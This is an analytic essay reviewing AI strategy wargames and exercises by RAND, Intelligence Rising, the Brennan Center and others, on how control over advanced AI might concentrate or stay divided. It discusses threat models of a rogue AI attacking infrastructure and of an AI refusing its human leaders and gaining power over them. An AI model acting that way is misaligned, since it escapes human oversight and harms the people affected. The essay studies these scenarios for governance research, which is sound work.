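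Exercises that RAND Europe reported on in July 2026 show how government support for a company can make that company harder to control. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. The German, Dutch and French officials played the cabinet of a government that had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks.

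According to Shamir and colleagues, acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had failed to govern it properly and accepting the political and economic consequences of moving against a strategic asset. The officials also had no independent way to measure how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on the developer's voluntary assessments, which might have been biased in its favour.

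The participants concluded that governments could use public funding and purchasing as leverage to get more information from developers. Requiring that information before paying would be much easier than demanding it during an attack. The same applies to Two Moonshots, where if Washington gave the company money, power and classified data without conditions, it might later have as little influence as the European cabinets and as much reason to protect the company's reputation.

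In the second half of the European exercises, a rival released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints. Until then, the cabinet could at least put pressure on one domestic developer. Now criminals could switch to the rival's model, and taking over FlowGPT's developer wouldn't have stopped them. Nationalising a company gives a state much less control over AI if an equally good model is freely available.

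In RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five tabletop exercises, a literature review and interviews to examine how businesses and civil society could help manage the risks of AI. They think governments alone are unlikely to keep up, because private firms do most of the leading research and regulation moves more slowly than the technology.

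This approach spreads responsibility more widely than a government takeover would, but not necessarily power. If "business" mainly means the few companies that build the most advanced AI, asking them to fill the gaps could let them make even more of the decisions. A union, an insurer or a hospital that can refuse to use an unsafe system would be more of a check on them.

### Emergency measures, the law and the public

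In Two Moonshots, the clearest pressure to centralise decisions came from participants who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage. They recommended a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's traditional processes.

How much power shifts to the President depends on which processes the government skips. Buying chips without competitive bidding saves a few months and perhaps wastes some money, but spending without asking Congress or ignoring a department's legal objections gives the President and a few advisers more power. The phrase "traditional processes" could cover any of these, so it doesn't prove that participants wanted to bypass Congress.

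How rushed participants felt depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Someone who thinks of it as a system that will soon surpass everyone at everything may feel that the government has weeks to act, while someone who pictures a very capable office assistant may see no need to bypass legal checks. They could hear the same briefing and agree about the value of those checks, but disagree about whether there was time for them.

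The Robot Insurgency groups also said they would favour more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones, because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. They expected emergency measures to have serious side effects on society and the economy, and asked for estimates of these effects before recommending any measures. Shutting down driverless vehicles, for example, might prevent an attack but also leave shops without food.

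Two of the four groups debated whether to give ordinary people a larger role. Some participants wanted something like civil defence, in which civilians might destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. Neither group reached a consensus, although both agreed that the government would need to communicate effectively. Smith and colleagues don't record any proposals to control the public through curfews, mass detention or censorship.

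In the European exercises, the officials spent much of their time debating whether the cyberattacks were a national crisis or a more routine problem, so they wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for escalation. Such thresholds could limit emergency powers. For example, parliament could decide beforehand that a cabinet may restrict an AI model only after attacks have disrupted hospitals in several regions. If the threshold were vague or very low, the cabinet could claim those powers almost whenever it liked.

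RAND's largest published set of games is about a slower kind of emergency. Sytsma and colleagues cover 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, using one scenario about an economic crisis and another about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

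"Nearly every game" must mean well over half of the 26, which makes it a stronger frequency than most of those available for AI strategy games. But it describes how often players expressed a worry, not how often they wanted the state to take charge, and the government's problem in these games was mostly that it was too weak.

A government might respond to that weakness by gathering more power. For example, if millions of people lost their jobs and depended on a new state payment, whoever set its rules would have great influence over them. If AI companies voluntarily paid for it, they would have some of that influence instead. Sytsma and colleagues mention concentration of power, lost jobs and economic damage as possible effects of AGI.

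### China and the allies

In Robot Insurgency, how much force participants wanted to use depended largely on whom they blamed for the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war, which would call for an assertive response to keep China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

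Participants thought that choosing one of these responses would rule out the others. A government that has just moved its navy towards Taiwan will have trouble asking Beijing for urgent help a week later. Participants learn only in the second half of the scenario that an AI was to blame, so a group that had acted on a wrong guess would face this problem. All four groups said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI and that setting up a back channel beforehand would help.

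The players wanted to work with China, but they also worried that it or another state might take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this. Combining cooperation with deterrence would probably mean keeping military decisions in Washington while sharing information about the AI.

Two Moonshots split participants more deeply. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended holding back China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an entente with China.

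Part of the participants' disagreement was about how much the lead was worth. The United States would give up much more by agreeing to share it if reaching AGI first brought a lasting advantage than if China would catch up within a few months anyway. Participants wanted the government to be able to work out quickly which was true. Their views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a confrontation with China more likely.

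Racing China or reaching an entente with it could each give the American government more power over its own companies. The government might direct chips and electricity to one favoured lab to win a race, or it might have to inspect every lab and stop some of their research to keep an agreement with China. An entente would leave control more divided between the two countries, but control within the United States could be just as concentrated as in a race.

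The European officials had a narrower disagreement, about whether to share intelligence on the attacks only with close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Sharing only with close allies makes leaks less likely but leaves other countries easier to attack. The officials also found international negotiations too slow for the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

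### Checks on a single leader

A Canadian government exercise dealt with concentrated control more directly. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

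Participants spent a full day discussing five possible states of the world in 2030. In one, "Hypercompetition", two or more actors each have a superintelligence they can control, and the main danger is a war fought at machine speed. In another, "Hyperpower", there is only one controllable superintelligence, and the danger is global tyranny. The other three are a stall in AI progress, advanced AI that falls short of AGI, and a superintelligence that nobody can control.

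The workshop's recommendations include checks at all three levels of control. These should prevent the AI from being controlled by a chief executive and a few allies within a company, by a political or military leader within a country, or by a single country internationally. The recommendations are much more clearly against concentrated control than anything in RAND's account of Robot Insurgency.

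The Canadians had more reason to discuss the subject because it was in the background paper on the scenarios that the organisers sent them before the workshop. RAND's participants were responding to a rogue AI or a Chinese AGI programme, so their task didn't include dealing with a President who might misuse emergency powers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups alongside this recommendation, so the recommendation isn't entirely independent support for Forethought's argument.

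Canada's position may have mattered too. American participants could imagine their own government reaching AGI first and using it well, while Canadian officials had to consider a world in which the United States or China made the decisions and Canada lived with the results. The workshop's advice for countries in that position is to start building agreements that the leading AI powers could join later.

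Another recommendation would bar anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process had found the risk tolerable. This would require a lot of central authority, because somebody would have to inspect data centres and stop unauthorised projects. If one government did this alone, it might become the kind of hyperpower that the workshop warned about. The report therefore recommends international cooperation, with scientists helping to set the technical thresholds and citizens consulted on how much risk to accept.

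The Ottawa participants discussed scenarios without taking turns or playing opponents, so nobody had to get a rival to accept any of this. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that the final report doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views, so it would be wrong to read it as a policy that 30 people agreed on.

### From advice to control

After a group recommends centralising power, the government would still need to take several steps to gain control. If the President accepted a Robot Insurgency group's advice and ordered a shutdown of the most dangerous robots, officials would first have to work out which ones to stop. The participants weren't sure which infrastructure was most at risk, and started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

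The government then has to get the manufacturers to cooperate, including foreign ones that may not have to obey American orders. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the order might not reach them. If it did, the switches would still have to work on robots the AI already controlled. The government could have the authority to act and still fail at any of these steps.

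Companies might also resist. A real company in the Two Moonshots scenario could accept the government's money and then refuse to share its AGI, or offer access only to a weaker version. Two Moonshots has no company player, so participants never find out how much they would have to concede. American teams in Intelligence Rising did face that resistance, and often ended up with a partnership after hoping for more.

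The European exercises suggest that governments might hold back even before a company resists. No player could threaten the cabinet or appeal to the press on behalf of FlowGPT's developer, but officials still had to consider the embarrassment and cost of acting against the company. A group that recommends tough measures against an unfamiliar foreign company might be much gentler with one that its own ministers have publicly praised.

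Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have been working through how they would respond to crises, according to an October 2026 Axios report relayed in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026). The scenarios include huge cyberattacks enabled by their products and a political revolt after a catastrophe caused by their models. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has published results, so outsiders can't tell whether their executives would hand over a model if the government asked, or what they would want in return.

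## Which moves by other players prevented one side from taking control?

Players in Intelligence Rising often saw a rival's victory coming and tried to stop it. They signed treaties, stole the leader's AI, fought state takeovers in court and sometimes went to war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these moves but don't count how often each one worked. They also focus more on whether a game ended well than on whether power stayed divided. These outcomes can differ, since a safe Chinese victory might leave one state in control of everything and a nuclear war might leave nobody in control.

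### Early treaties

According to the facilitators, players had the best chance of a good ending if they recognised the danger early, spent years of game time building trust, and then signed a treaty with strict checks on states and companies. For example, the United States and China might agree to slow research until they could verify that RTAI would be safe. If everyone complies, no team can get far ahead, so control stays divided.

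Facilitators could test a treaty with a "defection check". After the teams had signed, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. The facilitator also told them how easy cheating would be, which depended on how much effort had gone into verification. Cheating would be harder if the governments had spent several actions on inspecting data centres than if they had only signed a joint statement.

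The main drawback of a treaty is that inspections use up actions. A government has two actions per round, so if it uses one on inspections, it has only one left for everything else. Players rarely prioritized auditing the labs. Some governments took strong action on AI safety early in the game but turned to other goals just as the companies neared RTAI.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow RTAI down or develop it jointly, and at least one team usually defected. This can happen even if most players are honest. If four teams sign a treaty and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of cheating, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one will. The defector usually had a lot of research capacity, so it could make good use of the time while others held back. A badly verified treaty can therefore help one side take control, because it slows down only the honest teams.

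*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyses when two blocs would keep an agreement like this. It assumes that cooperation would preserve the current balance of power, while a race might end in a great-power war, catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it. A bloc that defects is more likely to win the race. But a rival that notices can also abandon the agreement, which puts both blocs back in the race.

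To see how much verification this takes, suppose a bloc values winning outright at 100, keeping the balance of power at 50, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. An open race is worth only 30, because it has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the blocs are otherwise evenly matched. If cheating is worth 80 when the rival doesn't notice and leads to an open race when it does, a bloc should comply only if the chance of detection is above 60 per cent. A bloc that thinks a race has only a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe would value it at 45 and, with the other values unchanged, should comply only if the chance of detection is above 86 per cent.

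Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. The same paper warns that agreements based only on verification could become unstable and dangerous in some circumstances. For instance, if a bloc could build an unbeatable lead within a month of cheating, inspections every six months would be of little use.

### Deals in the last round

Many teams put off negotiating until someone was about to finish RTAI. This was especially common when the players portrayed American and Chinese leaders realistically. The talks usually failed because the teams had to settle everything at once, including who could deploy a system, how safe it had to be and what the other side would get in return.

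Teams found it hard to agree even on safety. Some safety research was secret, and some teams had ignored the public research, lacked the skill to use it, or had no time to adapt it to a system it wasn't designed for. So a team that was far ahead on safety might consider a joint deployment reckless, while its rival might see the objection as an excuse to finish first.

When teams drafted a deal in a hurry, defections often led to cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes. Because teams act simultaneously, a team that keeps its word in the last round learns of cheating only when the game is nearly over. If the treaty had been in place since the second round, the honest teams could have restarted their research or imposed sanctions, and the defector would have had more to lose.

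In the online game that China won, even a slowly negotiated treaty collapsed. It had done little to restrain China's secret build-up of cyber power. The player running China later wrote that Alphabet's breach of the treaty had given China a defensible moral reason to attack, which made it hard for America's partners to object.

### Pausing before the most advanced AI

In Intelligence Rising, teams often prevented a catastrophe by pausing before AGI or Comprehensive AI Services, which gave them time to check that their AI was safe. At least one team argued for safety in almost every game, though some may have done so mainly to gain soft power. Even with a sincere advocate, a good ending was far from certain.

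A pause keeps the leader from winning while it lasts but doesn't necessarily narrow its lead. If Alphabet is two technologies ahead when everyone stops, it will still be two ahead when they start again, unless somebody catches up in secret. The American-led pause in one AI 2027 game kept humans in control, but it isn't clear how they shared that control.

A pause also needs somebody to spend resources on safety research that every team can use. Some teams will leave that work to others while spending their own resources on more powerful AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think agreements to share safety research are still worthwhile, because a team that contributes nothing may at least deploy a safer system.

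*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a way for the United States to pause without simply handing the lead to China. An American project that stopped because of imminent catastrophic risk would tell China it had stopped, ideally share verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities, and start working towards a non-proliferation treaty. If the evidence convinced Chinese leaders that their own project faced the same danger, they would have a reason to stop too. If it didn't, they would have learned this was a good time to overtake the United States.

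### Stealing the leader's AI

When a theft in the final round gave both blocs a chance to deploy RTAI, the facilitators sometimes saw them start negotiating and sometimes attack each other. In other such games nobody responded, and both blocs rolled to see whether their systems were safe.

The theft divides control only if both systems are safe. Suppose Alphabet's system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. China steals it but has no time to adapt Alphabet's safety research, so the Chinese version has a 60 per cent chance. If both sides deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is only 48 per cent. The theft has prevented an American monopoly but raised the chance of disaster from 20 to 52 per cent.

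### Attacks by the runner-up

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching RTAI. In one of the facilitators' examples, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is working on RTAI and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the research or position themselves to steal it. Other attacks used conventional forces or autonomous weapons, and a few games included nuclear strikes.

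*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses why a state might take such a risk. Scholars since Thucydides have seen shifts in the balance of power as a cause of war, because a state may fear that a rival will overtake it. No authority stands above the great powers today, but a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace this system with a hierarchy. A runner-up that expects to end up at the bottom may prefer a dangerous war now to certain defeat later.

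Some attackers were also worried about safety. China was more likely to attack when the race was mainly between two American companies that were both neglecting safety. But good safety work didn't protect the leader from attack. The facilitators often saw a state that was behind start a conflict to stop its rival's values from becoming permanent, which made even very strong safety efforts useless. The Chinese government may fear an American AI that works perfectly as much as a faulty one.

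According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, safety research and the leader's pool of researchers, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy RTAI before they understood the situation. Over the years they ran the game, they became significantly more worried about a direct war over AI.

An attack could still work for the attacker. In the online game, China's strike on Alphabet kept another side from taking control and helped China take it. This fits poorly with the facilitators' claim of "never", unless the game is outside their sample or they count a Chinese dictatorship over the world as a bad ending.

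### Promising rivals their autonomy

The facilitators' main proposal for preventing these attacks is an agreement that whoever gets RTAI first will let other states keep their autonomy and values. Unlike a treaty to stop research, it would allow one side to win but limit what the winner could do. The facilitators came to see such a guarantee as critical in games where only one RTAI system would dominate.

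A winner's guarantee of the runner-up's autonomy can prevent an attack even if the runner-up doesn't fully trust it. Suppose the runner-up values its own victory at 100, keeping its autonomy at 60 and living under its rival's rule at zero. An attack is worth only 30 because it will probably end badly. The runner-up should accept the guarantee if it thinks the winner is more than 50 per cent likely to keep it.

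The answer depends on how much autonomy the winner offers. China might allow Western states to build their own RTAI, or require them to use Chinese systems, which would probably follow Chinese principles on censorship and monitoring citizens. If the second offer is worth only 40 to the United States, the Americans should accept it only if they are at least 75 per cent confident that China will keep its word. An American guarantee to China would raise a similar problem.

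Both sides would also have to accept that a form of government they oppose might last forever. A promise to respect every state's autonomy also doesn't settle what counts as a state. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention the disputes over Taiwan and between the two Koreas, and Russia's attempts to annex territory. China could sincerely promise to leave other countries alone while regarding Taiwan as part of China.

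### Why would the winner keep its promise?

Before anyone has RTAI, a state has good reasons to keep its promises, because its rivals can respond to a broken one with sanctions, an arms race or a war. RTAI might take away those reasons by making the state too powerful for anyone to punish. This creates a commitment problem, in which both sides might prefer a deal but the weaker side can't rely on it because the stronger side will later be free to break it.

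Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the two sides would have to make the promise hard to break before the first RTAI was finished. They suggest building technical measures into the AI and backing them with strong institutions. The rival would help design the measures, and inspectors would watch the system's development to check that it included them. For example, China's system might have to refuse any order to shut down Western data centres, and American inspectors would need to confirm that China hadn't trained another version without this restriction.

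These inspections would involve some of the most secret technology either state has, and the facilitators say they would take more cooperation on sensitive security technology than states have ever managed. The inspections could also make theft easier, since an inspector who understands a system well enough to check it may learn how to build one. They would have to continue after the first RTAI was running, and the winner would have to be unable to throw out the inspectors. Otherwise, it could use the RTAI to develop a successor without any restrictions.

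Another possible answer is to leave the loser enough power to respond. If Western states could finish their own RTAI soon after China did, China would have less to gain from breaking its word, but it could still use its lead to stop them. The facilitators also mention an international project to develop safe RTAI, similar to the Large Hadron Collider or the International Space Station. No state would then have to trust another to share its victory, but the members would need to agree on who gives the system its orders.

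The game can't show whether any of this would work, because it ends when a player wins by safely developing RTAI, which is roughly when the winner would have to start keeping its promise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no example of a winner who kept or broke an autonomy guarantee. Their evidence for the idea is what they saw happen when a runner-up had no such guarantee and panicked.

### Congress, the courts and the companies

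When Congress, the courts and the companies resisted an American takeover enough to reduce it to a partnership, the government and the company shared control, but voters and other countries didn't gain any.

A rich company's bargaining power limits what the President can do, but it also makes the company harder for anyone to restrain. In the early free-form games, some players tried taxing or breaking up the technology companies, but Avin and colleagues don't say how these moves turned out. A break-up might spread power more widely than nationalisation would, though it could also help China overtake the weakened American companies.

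The evidence about Congress is weaker because nobody plays it. When Congress blocks a takeover, the outcome mostly reflects how the facilitator expects American politics to work.

Congressional resistance does not always make things safer, either. In the online game, Congress stopped the American team from submitting to China, but the team then turned to a desperate attempt at AGI and a nuclear attack, and China gained control anyway.

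### Does nationalisation divide power or concentrate it?

Nationalisation stops a company from taking control. The facilitators may also have found it so useful for coordination partly because a treaty is easier to keep with fewer independent parties. If each government takes over its company, a treaty between four teams becomes one between two. If each party has a 20 per cent chance of cheating, as before, the chance that at least one will cheat falls from 59 to 36 per cent.

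The risk per party might rise, because a government that owns an AI project has more to gain from cheating. Even in the few games that combined nationalisation with international agreements, deception sometimes made the agreements collapse and led to conflict at the end.

Nationalisation can therefore help keep control divided between countries while concentrating it within each one, because no independent company is left to refuse the government's orders.

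The facilitators call for safeguards but don't specify what would stop a president or a project's leaders from misusing the AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* deals with part of this problem by recommending a detailed plan for responding to an attempted power grab by people inside the project. The plan would be about as specific as the nuclear war plan the United States had from 1961 to 2003. The people carrying it out would have to be people who didn't take orders from the plotters, and the plan would be much less useful if the President was one of the plotters.

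As a compromise, the government and the company could form a partnership in which both had to approve deploying RTAI. This would be a stronger check than leaving the decision to the company, but it might not last long if China was about to finish its own RTAI and one partner thought the other was wasting time.

### Courts, governors and generals in the Brennan Center's exercises

Intelligence Rising has no separate players for Congress, the courts or the army, but a series of exercises about American democracy, not AI, had them. The Brennan Center, a think tank at New York University's law school, ran five exercises on an authoritarian president in May and June 2024. The 175 participants included former cabinet secretaries, members of Congress and generals. Its report, *How to Harden Our Defenses Against an Authoritarian President* (2024), describes one exercise in which the president ordered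 troops to clear protesters from the streets. A judge dismissed the opposition's lawsuit, and when the House of Representatives moved to cut off funding, the attorney general found the money in existing budgets. The president had more trouble with people whose cooperation the plan required. Governors from both sides wanted to keep their National Guard troops, and generals asked what the mission was and which rules would apply to the use of force. The president fired two generals but eventually gave up on calling up the entire Guard.

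Delay generally worked better than lawsuits, but it reduced the damage rather than stopping the president. In two of the five games, the president's team overwhelmed the opposition by acting on many fronts at once. Rosa Brooks, who helped lead the exercises, wrote in The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It* that the courts mostly let the president's actions proceed, and that the president sometimes ignored rulings that blocked them. In The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, she wrote that large protests consistently backfired because the president's team portrayed them as riots. Five games based on one politician's promises are a small sample, but they suggest that Intelligence Rising facilitators may be making Congress and the courts too strong if they let one failed roll there stop a takeover. A president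 with obedient AI systems might also need fewer of the officials who caused the delays.

### The counter-moves compared

The table also includes moves from the AI 2027 and RAND exercises.

| Counter-move | Evidence | Effect on control | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early treaty with verification | Intelligence Rising: few agreements on RTAI, with frequent defections | Stays divided while everyone complies | Uses up policy actions; honest teams can fall behind |
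| Deal in the last round | Intelligence Rising: usually failed | Seldom settled | Cheating, followed by cyber or military conflict |
| Pause | Intelligence Rising: facilitators' impression that it often helped. AI 2027: held in one game; collapsed in an adaptation | Nobody wins for now, but the leader may stay ahead | Rivals can catch up in secret |
| Guarantee of autonomy | Intelligence Rising: facilitators' proposal, with no published results | Would limit what the winner can do | No reliable way to enforce it |
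| Resistance from Congress and the courts | Intelligence Rising: extra dice rolls. Brennan Center: mostly ineffective in five games | Often leaves AI companies in charge of deployment | Slow; a determined president may ignore it |
| Company bargaining | Intelligence Rising: companies "often" kept the decision to deploy | Divided between state and company | Secret deals and deception |
| Theft of the leader's AI | Intelligence Rising: among the most common events | Adds a second holder | More chances of an unsafe system |
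| Attack by the runner-up | Intelligence Rising: "quite a few games" | Can move to the attacker | Loss of safety research; nuclear war in a few games |
| Delay by officials and governors | Brennan Center: slowed the president in several games | Somewhat less concentrated | Officials lose their jobs |
| Refusal by the AI | AI 2027 and similar exercises: players' accounts of three games | Limits human leaders | The AI gains power over them |
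| Emergency shutdown | RAND: all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted one. AI 2027: came too late in one game | Untested in RAND's format | Economic disruption; switches that a government could misuse |

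## How far do the results depend on the rules and the players?

The three people who ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising had also helped design the game and later wrote the study about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this let them push the stories in particular directions, knowingly or not. A facilitator who expects AI companies to outgrow governments could write that expectation into the rules, favour the company when a government tries to take it over, and afterwards remember those games as typical. The three are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they swapped lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three strangers would be.

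At least one design choice probably favoured the companies. The designers made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly to show players that progress could surprise them and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. Faster progress makes it harder for a government with two actions per round to keep up. The designers reply that the game's pace has since proved more accurate than they expected. That is a good defence of the speed, but it doesn't show whether two actions per round is a realistic limit for a government.

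As a precaution, each facilitator wrote down his answers alone before the group session, and the author who led that session had never run a game. In the early games, players could also object to the facilitator's rulings in a debrief. Avin and colleagues considered this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build and run their own games so that everyone can compare results.

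### Who plays and who is missing

Twenty-one of the 43 games were for groups in Britain, seven for groups in the United States, six for groups elsewhere in Europe and one for a group in Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, and the players tended to be young, well educated and fairly affluent.

The choice of players matters most for the findings about China. Many players were more comfortable playing Western leaders and companies than Chinese ones, and the facilitators think even a confident portrayal may be inaccurate. When players have the Chinese government and Tencent plan every move together, they may be reproducing how Chinese politics works or only what people in London believe about it. Games with former Chinese officials and technology executives would help show which it is.

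The players' interest in AI risk could bias the results in either direction. If it makes them more cautious than real executives, the finding that no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns is even more worrying. But people who have read a lot about AI races may play executives as reckless because they expect them to be. The players' professions also affected their play. Those with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets.

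The game also has few player roles. Designers have to leave out what matters less so that players aren't overwhelmed by detail, as War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* explains. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the effect of extra actors "may be marginal", as it was in the early free-form games.

This reply is more convincing about who builds the most advanced AI first than about who controls it afterwards. Generals and state governors can't build AI, but in the Brennan Center's exercises they did more to slow the president than the courts did. In the free-form games, the facilitator also decided what an extra actor could achieve. A facilitator who doubts that a strike by AI engineers would work will rule that it fails, and may then conclude that engineers don't matter.

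The designers think a full-scale wargame with many more actors would be wise, and they admit that their game handles start-ups badly. They gave Microsoft a seat mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. A team playing Microsoft can't easily show what happens if the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft want different things.

### Could one company capture the future?

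Many players doubted that one company could take lasting control, and they may be right, because money alone doesn't let a company overrule a state that can send police to its data centres. The facilitators offered the East India Company as a counterexample, which gives some support to both sides. The company had its own army and ruled much of India for generations, but it traded under a royal charter, and the British government took over its territories in 1858.

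Players may also dismiss some outcomes because they fail to imagine them. Avin and colleagues cite DeWeerd's finding that readers tended to reject predictions that differed from their own, yet accepted the same kind of event once it had happened. A player who has never seen a company defeat a modern government may conclude that none could.

American companies in the 43 games often became rich and influential enough to avoid a full takeover. This seems to count against the players' objection, but the facilitators had decided that money and soft power would protect a company. If another facilitator let the president send in federal marshals, the same company might lose in one round.

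A fairer test would brief half of the company teams on how a company might take control and leave the other half to work it out themselves. Lawyers and security experts could then judge how credible each attempt was without knowing which teams had been briefed. If the briefed teams made many more credible attempts, the earlier resistance was probably a failure of imagination.

The players' objection seems sound if the company is merely rich, but it is much weaker if the company's AI is far ahead of anything the government has, because the government might need that AI to run its own police, army and courts.

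### Goals that assume a power grab

Designers can make a struggle for control more likely before play begins. In *No Man's Land*, Lux Capital gives the new president four years to fire all federal workers and replace them with AI. The eight players are five company chiefs, a defence official, a budget director loyal to the president's plan and a congressional liaison who guards against executive overreach. If a game ended with one person and a collection of AI systems running the government, it might provide some evidence about whether Congress could stop this, but no evidence that presidents tend to want it.

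Contrary built a game set in the world of *AI 2027* for a research retreat, with five teams and an AI that decides what their moves achieve. The American team is supposed to keep its lead in AI and prevent anyone else, including its own AI labs, from accumulating "unchecked power". The leading lab has to avoid nationalisation, so the instructions put it in conflict with the government. A team of allied countries has to keep any single actor from dominating. The American team's goals don't mention limiting its own power, so it could nationalise both American labs and still meet those goals.

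Several teams can reach RTAI in the same game of Intelligence Rising, but the victory conditions also reward a team for getting far ahead of its rivals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly but not explicitly zero-sum, and say they would expect deception in such a game. The victory conditions may therefore explain part of the cheating they saw.

An experiment with AI players suggests that a stated goal can change the outcome. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, set up a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. When the AI players chose their own aims, they avoided war, even after Red received extra nuclear weapons. When the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they treat the result as a hypothesis. Researchers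 could test it on Intelligence Rising by telling half the groups how to win and the other half only to act as their characters would.

### What can 6 or 43 games show?

Suppose that none of the six groups in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario had asked the government to nationalise the AI company. If a share *p* of all similar groups would ask for this, the chance that six independent groups all fail to ask is (1 − *p*)⁶. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 per cent:

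1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

So even if 39 per cent of such groups would ask for nationalisation, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing no requests in six runs. The table gives this upper limit for other numbers of runs.

| Independent runs in which the outcome never occurs | Highest true rate at the 95 per cent limit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 43 | 7% |
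| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are not fully independent, because three facilitators ran them all. If each facilitator's rulings completely determined whether an outcome could occur, the games would provide only about as much evidence as three independent games, and the limit would be 63 per cent.

A milder version is more plausible. Statisticians measure the similarity of results within a group with a correlation between 0 and 1. If we divide the games equally, each facilitator ran about 14. With a correlation of 0.2, the 43 games would count as 43 ÷ (1 + 13 × 0.2), or about 12 independent games, and the limit would be 22 per cent.

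The number of runs should also include only those in which the outcome could have happened. No team delayed RTAI over imminent safety concerns, but a team could do so only if RTAI was within its reach. If that was true in 20 independent games, a delay might still occur in up to 14 per cent of such games.

These limits apply to games with the same rules and similar players, and the real-world rate can differ. If a facilitator always lets the courts block nationalisation, a thousand games will produce no takeovers and an upper limit of 0.3 per cent, but they will provide no evidence about what real courts would do. Workshop participants also aren't representative of real presidents.

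Avin and colleagues tried to make the frequency of events in the early games more realistic. They suggested, for example, that one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely. This helps to avoid games in which everyone does the obvious thing, but the probabilities are still the players' own estimates.

### What wargaming scholars expect from games

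Many wargames aren't meant to estimate probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Bartels's classification, in which policy games can draw out how experts think a problem works, compare decisions under different conditions, look for new options or judge players against a standard. Of these, only the comparison resembles an experiment. Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, though its designers also find it useful for exploring possible futures. A single game of it can reveal a route to concentrated control that nobody had considered.

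A single game can also change people's minds. Proud Prophet, an American wargame held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the result shocked the players and helped to turn American policy against the belief that leaders could control how far a nuclear war escalated. Officials who had held that belief could learn from one failure without knowing how often such failures would happen.

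League and Dawson think games can test hypotheses too, if designers control the variables and run enough of them. Most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed didn't do this adequately. They also warn that games give players a strong bias towards action. A team with two actions to choose each round will usually find something to do, while a real president might ignore AI for a year. This could make takeovers, treaties and attacks more common in games than in reality.

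The facilitator's influence may be the largest problem. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, cites the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, who considers the adjudicator the "dominant player" because the adjudicator decides what each move achieves and so controls the reality that everyone else sees. Downes-Martin thinks researchers should analyse adjudicators' behaviour just as they do players'. He also thinks the reasons players give for their decisions are more worth keeping than the decisions themselves.

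Epstein tested how much the adjudicator matters in an exercise about an AI hacking incident. The players' 378 actions over nine games followed a script, and Epstein kept every dice roll the same while changing who set the difficulty. Under the original rulebook, 271 actions succeeded. When an AI adjudicator could adjust the rulebook's difficulty, about 5 per cent of the outcomes changed. When it could set the difficulty itself, about 12 per cent changed.

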